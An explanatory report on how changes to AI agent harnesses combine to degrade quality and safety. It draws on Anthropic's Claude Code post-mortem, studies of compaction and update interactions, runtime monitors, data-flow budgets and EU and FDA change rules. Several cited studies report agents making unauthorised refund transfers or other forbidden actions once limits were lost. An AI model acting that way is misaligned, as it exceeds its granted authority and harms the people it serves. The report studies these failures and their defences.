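With each request, Claude Code sends the session so far, including the model's earlier reasoning. Prompt caching stores this text in processed form, so the next request costs less. After a period of inactivity, the cache drops the text, and the model must process all of it again at the next request. In an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, one message sent after an idle hour in a 900,000-token session could use up a significant part of a user's allowance (quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*).

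On 26 March Anthropic released a change to make that message cheaper and faster. It failed in these steps:

1. A session sat idle for more than an hour, so its cached text was gone.
2. When the user returned, Claude Code instructed the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. Anthropic meant this to happen once, after which Claude Code would send the full reasoning history again.
3. A bug left the instruction switched on, so every later request in the session discarded the older reasoning too.
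4. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and the model lost even its reasoning from the current task.
5. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out unexpectedly fast.

The model still had the record of its actions, but not the reasoning behind them. Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop's developer uses Claude Code to repair the refund tool. The model works out that it must not rename a certain database column, because the accounting software reads it. Leaving the column alone is not an action, so the record doesn't show that decision, and the model may rename the column when the developer comes back from lunch.

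Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case. But in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a commentary on the post-mortem, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

### A limit of 25 words

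On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep most final answers under 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the new line included, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

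As with Grok in 2025, an instruction about style had effects beyond style. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", but it doesn't identify those changes or give separate scores, so nobody outside the company can check whether they interacted. It also doesn't report how many evaluations it ran before one showed a drop, though finding the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

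### Which change caused which complaint

The post-mortem's dates give this timeline. The last three columns show which changes were active.

| Dates in 2026 | Days | Medium effort by default | Old reasoning cleared every turn | Length limit in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–26 March | 22 | yes | no | no |
| 26 March–7 April | 12 | yes | yes | no |
| 7–10 April | 3 | no | yes | no |
| 10–16 April | 6 | no | no | no |
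| 16–20 April | 4 | no | no | yes |

Two of the changes overlapped for 12 of the 47 days. The third, the length limit, overlapped with neither, but it was introduced on 16 April, the same day as Opus 4.7. Users who switched to the new model that day couldn't tell whether the model or the prompt had caused any difference they noticed. Users who stayed on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 also got the length limit, although Anthropic had written it with Opus 4.7 in mind.

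During the 12 days of overlap, sessions ran in four configurations, at medium or high effort and with or without an idle hour. Anthropic has published no failure rates for any of them. Comparing the four rates could help show whether less reasoning and lost reasoning made each other worse, but the comparison would be unreliable because users chose their own effort level, and those who chose high probably had harder tasks. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by assigning users to the changes at random.

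Anthropic began investigating in early March, when the complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. The combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline because each change reached different users on different dates. At first, neither staff use nor internal evaluations reproduced the problems.

Two unrelated experiments helped to hide the caching bug. One, on message queuing, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. The bug involved the API, the model's reasoning and Claude Code's handling of history together, and appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic needed more than a week to find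 and confirm the cause.

### An outside analysis of 6,852 sessions

Before the post-mortem, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, published an analysis on GitHub that found a sharp decline in Claude Code's work. According to TechRadar, she wrote that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a fuller text with the same figures, covers sessions from 30 January to 1 April. Claude wrote this text from the session logs.

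| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 March | 8–23 March | 24 March–1 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

The symptoms fit Anthropic's account well, but the timing fits only partly. A model that reasons less would likely check less before it edits, and interruptions nearly doubled around the time of the caching bug. But files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 3.2 in the week of 23 February, before any of the three changes. The analysis also estimates that reasoning had become 67% shorter by late February.

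Cherny, replying to Laurenzo as bcherny, mentioned a change that the post-mortem doesn't list as a cause. From 9 February, Opus 4.6 set the length of its own reasoning, whereas earlier models had a fixed budget. This change fits the February decline better than anything in the post-mortem, though Cherny said the team had evaluated it carefully. He also rejected Laurenzo's main explanation, a setting that hid the model's reasoning, saying it affected only the display.

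The data are too limited to settle the question. They come from one user's projects. In early March that user went from running one to three sessions at once to running ten or more, which could have caused some of the later interruptions. The data also end before Anthropic reversed any of the changes, so they don't show whether the numbers recovered.

### The promised reforms

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code. For every change to the system prompt, it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model and remove individual lines to measure their effect. Changes meant for one model would apply only to that model. It also promised to improve its automated code review. Any change that might reduce intelligence would get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

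These reforms address the known causes, but the last one depends on someone recognising the risk in advance. Anthropic regarded the caching change as an efficiency improvement, so engineers might not have applied the stricter process to it. The post-mortem also doesn't mention safety tests.

There is little public evidence on whether the reforms work. InfoQ reported one Reddit user's claim that the length instructions stayed in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal, but nobody else seems to have verified it. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the code that had caused the caching bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one known bug and included no count of false alarms. In October, InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported that Claude now writes about 90% of the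 tool's code and that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. If nobody has a complete picture of the code, as Anthropic says, more rounds of review may not help with a bug that spans several systems.

### Whether such changes also affect safety

To answer this, Anthropic would have to count unauthorised or destructive actions, such as deleting files outside the project, as well as solved coding tasks. With the model fixed, testing every combination with and without each of the three changes gives eight configurations. The tests would need to include sessions with an idle hour and tasks in which a forbidden action is possible. Each configuration would need about 2,300 runs for an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 2% from one of 1%.

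Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the caching bug in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*. They deleted the reasoning from earlier turns of tool-using sessions and kept the actions and results. For five of eight open models, the task success rate changed by about three percentage points or less. Baichuan-M2-32B's rate fell from 51.8% to 0.5%, while that of Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size, stayed at about 40%. Some of the damage did not show up in success rates. On one task, Qwen3-8B still finished but made 410 tool calls where it had needed 6. The study did not measure unsafe actions.

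Two other studies did measure unsafe actions, in agents that had lost their rules rather than their reasoning. Both concern compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on ordinary jobs in a simulated workplace, varying whether the summary left out the limits on the agent's authority and whether a forbidden action was technically possible.

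| Runs with an unauthorised effect | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the input | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits missing from the summary | 0% | 55.0% |

The interaction contrast is 55.0 − 9.3 − 0 + 0, or 45.7 percentage points. In a separate set of jobs, including customer refunds, agents without the limits made unauthorised refund transfers in 48% of runs. The researchers found no violations in any of these jobs when they put the limits back. But they had removed the limits on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real summary would lose them.

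In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) let models write the summaries, under a tight word limit. Seven models never broke a rule while they had the full session, but broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. Chen found no loss for rules in the system message, which harnesses usually keep intact. The shop should therefore put its refund limit there rather than in a document that the assistant loads during the conversation.

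Claude Code's bug was narrower because it deleted the model's reasoning but left the user's instructions in place. The danger would come from losing limits the model had worked out for itself, like the column it must not rename. Li and colleagues deleted this kind of reasoning, so their method could measure the danger if it also counted forbidden actions.

Results on reasoning effort are mixed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests that a model has to piece together. Without long surrounding text, GPT-oss-120b responded safely to 72% at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested agents moving through an environment that keeps changing while they reason. One model, Sol, had a collision count of 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at a higher setting. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports that explicit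 reasoning can make agents less safe. Effort levels differ between providers, but GPT-oss-120b and Sol both improved most between low and medium. Claude Code's default went from high to medium. A similar step barely changed GPT-oss-120b's rate of safe responses and coincided with fewer collisions for Sol.

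## Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its three changes to Claude Code interacted, but *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested updates to another agent both separately and together in more than 2,000 cases. It found pairs of updates that passed their tests separately but led to unsafe actions when combined.

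The agents in the study update their own harness by saving notes from earlier tasks in a memory, revising their prompts, writing reusable procedures called skills, and building new tools. Zhang and colleagues took one published method for each kind of update and ran them all in a shared harness, so that updates from different methods could interact. The model was always Qwen3-32B, with fixed weights. Nobody attacked the agent or planted a harmful update.

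### Four configurations for each pair

The paper opens with an invented example. An agent follows the rule that anyone in an authorised group may use the company's bank accounts. The agent's prompt lists the group's members, and its memory lists the accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account. With only the first update, Bob can't use the new account because the agent doesn't know about it. With only the second, the agent knows about the account but doesn't treat Bob as authorised. With both, Bob can use the new account, although nobody decided that he should. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the people who accepted the updates intended, which neither update records.

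To find actual failures, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent the same request in four configurations: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept a case only if the agent was safe in the first three configurations and still did its job with each update alone. Otherwise they might have blamed the pair for a failure that one update caused by itself, or accepted an update that was safe only because it made the agent useless. They finalized the list of cases before looking at any results for the pairs.

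A case counted as a failure if the agent broke the benchmark's safety rules with both updates in place and its action log showed that the violation arose only in that configuration. The failure rate in the other three configurations is zero because of how the cases were selected, so the share of cases that fail equals the interaction contrast.

### How many pairs failed

The tests used three benchmarks, each a set of simulated jobs with working tools. Each case below is a pair of updates tried on one request. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the last column adds them using Wilson's method.

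| Benchmark | Cases tried | Cases kept | Unsafe only together | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% (9.4–20.3%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% (5.1–47.7%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% (1.0–2.4%) |

The AgentDojo rate is about nine times the Agent Security Bench rate, probably because of how the researchers built the cases. All 60 AgentDojo requests were versions of one task, a refund calculation. The researchers combined them with only ten pairs of updates, and every pair included the same new tool. The 157 cases are therefore far from independent, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval. The paper doesn't show whether the 22 failures were spread over the ten pairs or came mostly from one or two.

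Agent Security Bench is much broader, with 47 tasks for ten kinds of agent in fields such as law, medicine and education. Each agent received one powerful tool that its tasks didn't need, such as one that shuts down a system. The researchers wrote the updates from one task and tried them on others, which means many pairs may have had little to do with the request. The Agent-SafetyBench result comes from 11 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be almost anywhere from 5% to 48%. Zhang and colleagues say they didn't aim to estimate how common such failures are in any real system, and the spread supports that caution.

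On AgentDojo, the researchers excluded 443 of the 600 cases because the original agent was unsafe, or because a single update made it unsafe or spoiled its work. On Agent Security Bench, they had already rejected 61 of 235 sets of updates for similar reasons. Testing updates one at a time was therefore useful, but it didn't catch every problem.

Chance could explain some of the failures. Language models can respond differently to the same input, and the paper doesn't mention repeating any configuration. Suppose the agent misuses a new tool on 1.5% of runs, with or without a second update. The tool would usually pass its single test, and the pair would then fail 1.5% of the time, the rate on Agent Security Bench, even though the updates don't interact. Zhang and colleagues' inspection of the agent's actions makes this explanation less likely but can't rule it out. Repeated runs, like Xu and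 Wu's 50 per question, would show whether it is right.

The study also used only one model. In other experiments, the size of such effects, and sometimes their direction, has depended on the model. For example, Cartagena and Teixeira's paragraph about tools made GPT-5.2 less safe and DeepSeek safer. A stronger model might notice that Bob's access to the new account looks wrong, or it might make fuller use of a dangerous combination. The 14% figure therefore can't be applied to other agents, but the study does show that ordinary updates can cause these failures.

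### Failures that need three updates

Testing every pair of updates can also miss failures that appear only when three are combined. Zhang and colleagues tested sets of three updates in all eight configurations, and kept a set only if the agent was safe and useful in the seven configurations without all three. With all three updates, the agent failed in 15 of 138 cases on AgentDojo (10.9%, interval 6.7–17.2%) and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench (0.5%, interval 0.2–1.5%). The AgentDojo cases again come from a small pool, in this case nine sets of updates.

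The paper doesn't describe these 18 failures individually, but the kitchen-appliance shop can show how one might arise. Suppose its assistant must ask the manager before it refunds more than £100, and the refund tool rejects anything above that amount. The shop makes three changes:

- The memory gains a note that the manager approved a £300 refund for a particular customer in March, which staff paid by hand.
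- The prompt gains the line "Do not ask for an approval that is already on record."
- The refund tool's limit rises to £500.

With only the note and the new line, the assistant may skip asking the manager when the customer requests another £300, but the tool rejects the payment. With the note and the higher limit, it still asks the manager. With the new line and the higher limit, it finds no approval on record and asks. With all three changes, it pays £300 that nobody approved.

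### The cost of checking every combination

Suppose an agent has ten notes in memory, ten prompts or skills, and ten tools. There are three ways to choose two of these kinds, and each gives 10 × 10 pairs of items, or 300 pairs in all. Choosing one item of each kind gives 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 triples, for a total of 1,300 combinations.

With d kinds and n items of each, the number of combinations is

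(n + 1)^d − dn − 1.

Each kind contributes one of its n items or none, which gives (n + 1)^d selections. The formula then subtracts the dn selections with a single item and the one with no items.

A new tool adds 120 combinations to test, because it can form a pair with any of the 20 notes and prompts and a triple with any of the 100 ways to choose one note and one prompt. If the shop ran 1,000 requests on each combination, as in its email test, it would need 1.3 million runs at the start and another 120,000 for the new tool. An application with ten versions of each of its six layers would have 1,771,500 combinations, and one new version would add 161,050.

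These counts exclude combinations of updates of the same kind, such as two saved notes that are each harmless alone. Zhang and colleagues cite other research in which stored experiences that were individually harmless together weakened an agent's safety.

Testing the complete configuration before release avoids having to list the combinations, but it covers only those that the test requests happen to use. The note about the £300 refund could stay in the shop's memory for months before that customer wrote again.

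### A monitor that follows the combinations in use

Zhang and colleagues propose checking combinations while the agent works, and only when it uses them. Their program keeps a hypergraph. In an ordinary graph each link joins two points, but a link in a hypergraph can join three or more, which makes it possible to record a danger that needs three updates. The points are individual notes, prompts, skills and tools, and the links are combinations that might affect safety. The method has four steps:

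1. When an update arrives, the program adds each new item as a point.
2. It looks at existing links near the update, up to three steps away, and proposes new combinations that include the new item.
3. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, discards the implausible ones.
4. While the agent works, the monitor keeps track of which items are in use for the current decision. Once every item in a recorded combination is in use, the monitor checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

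The researchers compared this monitor with a check on every action and with two existing methods that test updates before release. One, SHE, re-evaluates the whole harness, and the other, HarnessLens, tests only the behaviour an update seems likely to affect. The table gives the number of failures that remained.

| | AgentDojo (157 cases) | Agent-SafetyBench (11) | Agent Security Bench (1,243) |
|---|---|---|---|
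| No protection | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| HarnessLens | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| SHE | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Hypergraph monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Check on every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of actions the hypergraph monitor checked | 33.6% | 20.1% | 24.6% |

Checking every action added 81 to 140 seconds per task, while the hypergraph monitor added 20 to 33 and stopped almost as many failures. Searching further from each update didn't help. On AgentDojo, extending the search from three steps to four raised the share of actions checked to 47.6% but still left two failures.

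A final test of the whole system is much better than none, but developers who rely on it can still miss failures. In SHE's results, the test missed six of the 22 AgentDojo failures.

The monitor judged each action by the benchmark's definition of a violation, which the researchers also used to count failures. A real application would lack that advantage. The results show that the hypergraph is good at deciding when to check, but not that a monitor would recognise an unsafe action in a shop, where nobody has written such a definition.

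The agents also became less useful. Every case in the table had passed the usefulness test with each update alone, but with both updates and the monitor, the agent completed its task in only 54.5% to 63.3% of cases. The paper gives no figure for the same pairs without a monitor, so the loss could come from the monitor, from combining the updates, or both. If combining the updates caused it, testing each update separately had missed a loss of usefulness far more common than the loss of safety.

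### The smallest counterexample

Two theoretical papers ask whether better component tests could ever guarantee that the whole system is safe. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that they can't, with an example of three capabilities. A capability is anything the system can do, and rules state which capabilities together produce another. Let u₁ be the ability to read customers' emails, u₂ the ability to send email, and f a forbidden result, the leak of one customer's details to another. There is a single rule:

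u₁ and u₂ together produce f.

The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything the system can reach from that set by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Here

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The first two sets are safe, but their union isn't. Someone who inspects u₁ alone will never find f, because f isn't there.

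The example works because the rule has two conditions. If every rule had only one condition, any chain of steps leading to f would start from a single capability, so one of the two sets would already have been unsafe alone. A diagram that shows only how one capability leads to another therefore can't represent the danger.

Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known that harmless privileges can combine into a harmful one, but presents the application of this idea to AI agents as new. The paper's method is the subject of a provisional patent. One of its other theorems, that each added capability brings diminishing gains, is wrong. In the example above, adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, but adding it to a set that contains u₁ gains two, u₂ itself and f. The main result doesn't depend on that theorem.

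Once the rules are known, computing a closure is fast and takes time proportional to the size of the rule list. Testing the 1,300 combinations takes a lot of work because nobody has that list for a language model. Zhang and colleagues' hypergraph is an attempt to guess the list.

The model also suits tools better than prompts and guardrails. Removing a capability in the model can never make a safe system unsafe, since fewer capabilities can't produce more results. But in Ying and colleagues' experiment, agents made far more unauthorised changes after the summary dropped the limits on their authority. The model doesn't contain probabilities either. The rule makes f possible whenever u₁ and u₂ are both present, no matter how often the assistant would leak an email.

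### Agents that are safe until the right message arrives

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that send each other messages. In its proof, a sender αᵢ transmits the number i and stops. A receiver βⱼ runs a dangerous program if it gets the number j, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, because senders never run anything and a receiver on its own gets no messages. A sender and a receiver together are unsafe exactly when i = j.

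This means no list of individually approved agents can allow every safe pair without also allowing an unsafe one, so a developer must approve pairs instead. The pairs α₁ with β₂ and α₂ with β₁ are both safe, so all four agents would have to be on the list. But the list would then also allow α₁ with β₁, which is unsafe.

The theorem concerns whole agents, but updates to a single agent in an application could create the same pattern. One update might make the assistant write a certain phrase in its notes, and another might make it treat that phrase as an approval.

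Franco and Gershenson cite, as a real-world parallel, a hacking incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and used the same channel to coordinate a cyberattack. They suggest the behaviour spread from agent to agent like an infection. That is plausible, but the incident doesn't show that each agent would have behaved safely alone.

They conclude, less pessimistically than their title suggests, that safe agents remain possible and that only complete verification is impossible. For agents with limited memory and running time, which includes all real ones, they show that checking safety is possible in principle but can take impractically long in the worst case.

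Neither proof shows that dangerous combinations are common. One unsafe pair among a million rules out a general guarantee, but a developer might never encounter it. Evidence of how common they are has to come from tests such as Zhang and colleagues', or from searches for flaws in real software. One such search, with a tool called ChainFuzzer, reported 365 vulnerabilities that involve several tools, in 19 of 20 real agent applications. This doesn't measure how often ordinary use goes wrong, because a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

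### The same problem in telephone software

Feature interactions in telephone networks are an older form of this problem. According to Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), separate telephone features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control the switches. She describes such a system as B + F₁ + F₂ + …, a base with features added one after another. Features added this way can conflict, as call waiting and call forwarding did.

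A 2003 review by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues describes a less obvious case involving two customers. Customer A has a feature that blocks outgoing calls to C, and customer B has one that forwards calls to C when B's line is busy. When A calls B and the line is busy, the network connects A to C. Both features work as designed, and neither customer has changed the other's service. The case of Bob and the new bank account follows the same pattern, since one list controls access and another change alters what the access leads to.

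Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, sort the remedies into avoidance, detection and resolution, and conclude that all are partial. Zhang and colleagues' four-way tests are a form of detection. Avoidance means designing the system so that certain interactions can't happen, which can restore some of the guarantee that the proofs rule out in general.

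### Data that can lose permissions but never gain them

The proofs cover systems in which any combination of parts may produce something new, but a developer can forbid certain kinds of combination. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for data moving between tools.

In one example, an agent has to prepare a summary for executives. It opens a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each step, but the email contains salaries that should have stayed inside the company.

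ChainCaps is a program between the agent and its tools that attaches a budget to every piece of data. The budget is the list of places where the data may still go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them could go:

budget(summary) = pass(summarise) ∩ budget(salaries) ∩ budget(web figures)

The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears in every list, and pass(summarise) is the largest budget that the summarising tool may pass on. Suppose the salaries may appear only on the user's screen, while the web figures may go to the screen or into an email. If the tool adds no restriction, the summary's budget contains only the screen. ChainCaps then lets the agent show the summary to the user but not email it.

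Each step can only shorten a list, so no chain of tools can restore a permission that a source lacked. If the final email is allowed, email was on the list of every source that contributed to it. In Spera's terms, the design removes the rule that lets two harmless abilities produce a leak.

The same design would help the shop's assistant, which could read customers' emails and send its own. If each customer's message carried the permission "may go only to this customer", the assistant could have both abilities without copying one customer's details into an email to another.

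The rule is deliberately cautious because ChainCaps can't detect which parts of the input a model used to write a sentence. Everything the model writes therefore gets the combined budget of everything it has read. If the shop's assistant read messages from two customers in one session, it could no longer email either of them. Jiang and colleagues reset the budget at the start of each task, which reduced wrongly blocked work on difficult legitimate tasks from 45% to 20%. The system also accepts signed, single-use permissions for exceptions, but the guarantee doesn't cover calls that use one.

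The researchers tested ChainCaps on 56 adversarial tasks and 26 legitimate ones, with five models. Without ChainCaps, restricted data reached a forbidden destination, or helped to authorise an action there, in 25% to 68% of adversarial runs, depending on the model. With it, the rate was 0% to 4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of the legitimate tasks. The rates without ChainCaps are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that concentrate on this kind of failure. Most of the remaining failures used routes that the program can't fully observe, such as a script that the agent writes to run later.

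The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- All relevant tool calls pass through ChainCaps, and it can see the data they move.
- The manifests, which are the files that describe each source and tool, are correct.
- The tool servers do what their manifests state.

Postmark-mcp would have violated the third assumption, because its server added the hidden recipient after the call had left the agent. Also, the guarantee covers only where data may go. It wouldn't have stopped the unapproved £300 refund, which sent no private data anywhere, and it doesn't make a misleading answer about refund rights less likely.

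The manifests were the weakest point in practice. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack with manifests written by experts, 90.9% with manifests written from a checklist, and 27.3% with naive ones. With the naive manifests, the agents also completed only half of the legitimate tasks. Every new tool needs a manifest, and updating a tool can make its manifest wrong.

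## What laws and regulators count as a change

Most developers decide for themselves whether to repeat their tests after a change, but in some fields laws or regulators influence that decision. The rules differ mainly in what triggers a new assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, the trigger is a change that affects a system's compliance or purpose. The European Commission's separate test for modified models is based on computing power. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices list their changes in advance, and US bank regulators leave most of the judgement to the banks.

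### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide whether someone is creditworthy. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The kitchen-appliance shop's assistant isn't high-risk because it answers questions about kettles, so the shop can edit it without a conformity assessment.

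Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

This definition doesn't depend on the size of the edit or the layer it belongs to. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, gives only two examples, a change of operating system and a change of software architecture. Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants, and its developer adds one line to the prompt, "Prefer candidates who can start immediately". The line may lower the ranking of applicants with long notice periods or children to care for, but the company can't tell by how much without testing. It therefore needs some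 of the results of a new assessment to decide whether it must do one.

The consultancy Sysart argues that providers should check every model update, prompt change and retrieval adjustment against the definition. This is a lot of work, but it follows from the wording, because any of these edits could affect compliance. The definition refers to "a change", so it is unclear whether providers should assess several small edits together.

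Planned changes get easier treatment. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The recital describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which saved notes and wrote their own skills, might fit that description. An application whose staff edit the prompt by hand does not fit it. Its provider may not need the exemption, though, because the definition already leaves out changes planned in the initial assessment. It is less clear how exact the plan has to be. A plan that said only "we will revise the prompt as needed" would cover every revision without any of them having been assessed.

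Article 25 covers companies that change a system somebody else built. A deployer becomes the provider, with a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Adding a prompt can be enough to change the purpose. If the shop had bought its assistant ready-made and added the line "Ask about the customer's income and decide whether to offer payment by instalments", the assistant would be judging creditworthiness, and the shop would have become the provider of a high-risk system.

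These duties don't apply yet because the Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In a draft of the amendment, the Council of the EU (2026) cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the bodies that will oversee assessments. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives providers a reason to put off such changes, including improvements.

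### The compute test for modified models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. A company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

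Companies often don't know that figure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the substitutes as a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 old chats of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the two quantities to compare are:

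shop's training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ operations

threshold: 10²³ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations

The shop used about 1/46,000 of the threshold compute and would need about 690 billion tokens of training text to reach the threshold. Compute is a reasonable proxy for how much a modification adds to a model's abilities, but a poor guide to whether the model still refuses. In *Skin-Deep*, training on 25 examples removed nearly all refusals.

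The Commission deliberately set the threshold high. It expects few current modifications to reach it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company whose modification reaches the threshold has limited duties, mainly to document the modification. Sources differ on how strict the threshold is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider, whereas Slaughter and May calls it an indicative criterion. If it is only indicative, a modification below the threshold that greatly increased a model's capabilities might still count.

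Prompts, documents and tools fall outside the test because adding them involves no training. They change the system around the model, and the rules on high-risk systems cover that system if it qualifies. Quantization also needs little or no training, so the test would miss a 4-bit copy even if the copy accepted many requests that the original model refused.

The test doesn't apply to the original provider. Anything that provider later does to the model, including fine-tuning it after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would therefore not have created a new model under these guidelines, however much the model's behavior changed. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date for companies that build on the model.

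### The FDA's change control plans

A company that sells a medical device in the US usually needs the FDA's authorisation first, and needs it again before a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. AI software may need repeated adjustment and could therefore need repeated applications, as the National Law Review points out, so this process suits it less well than it suits a hip implant. To address this, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and authorises both together. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance and revises a December 2024 version.

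Suppose a company makes software that reads a patient's notes and suggests drug doses to a nurse, using a collection of clinical guidelines. The collection goes out of date, so the company wants to replace it every three months. Its plan would need three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The company states what it will change and why. Here that is the guideline collection, limited to named medical bodies and to drugs the device already covers.
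- **Modification protocol.** The company sets out how it will make and test the change. It might rerun 5,000 past cases and release the update only if dangerous suggestions stay below a rate fixed in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of the change and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The company can then replace the collection every quarter without asking the FDA again, as long as it follows the plan, as Mondaq's *FDA's final guidance provides practical approach for AI-enabled devices implementing post-market modifications* describes. The plan doesn't cover adding a new group of drugs, so the ordinary rule applies to that change.

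For the impact assessment, the guidance recommends that manufacturers discuss how each modification affects the others and describe the collective effect of making all of them (FDA (2024) had this in the first version too). The EU's definition has no equivalent. If a company following the FDA's recommendation planned a new guideline collection and a new prompt, it would consider both together. The guidance doesn't require the company to test all four combinations of old and new versions, though, and a written discussion could easily miss an unexpected interaction.

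In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with such a plan for later modifications. The software does one narrow task, and its maker controls the model. The guidance covers AI-enabled device software in general and has no separate rules for language models, but it suits them less well. A manufacturer that rents its model from another company can plan to move to a successor version and set in advance the tests that version must pass, but it can't describe what the successor will do differently because the manufacturer doesn't know.

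### Model risk guidance for US banks

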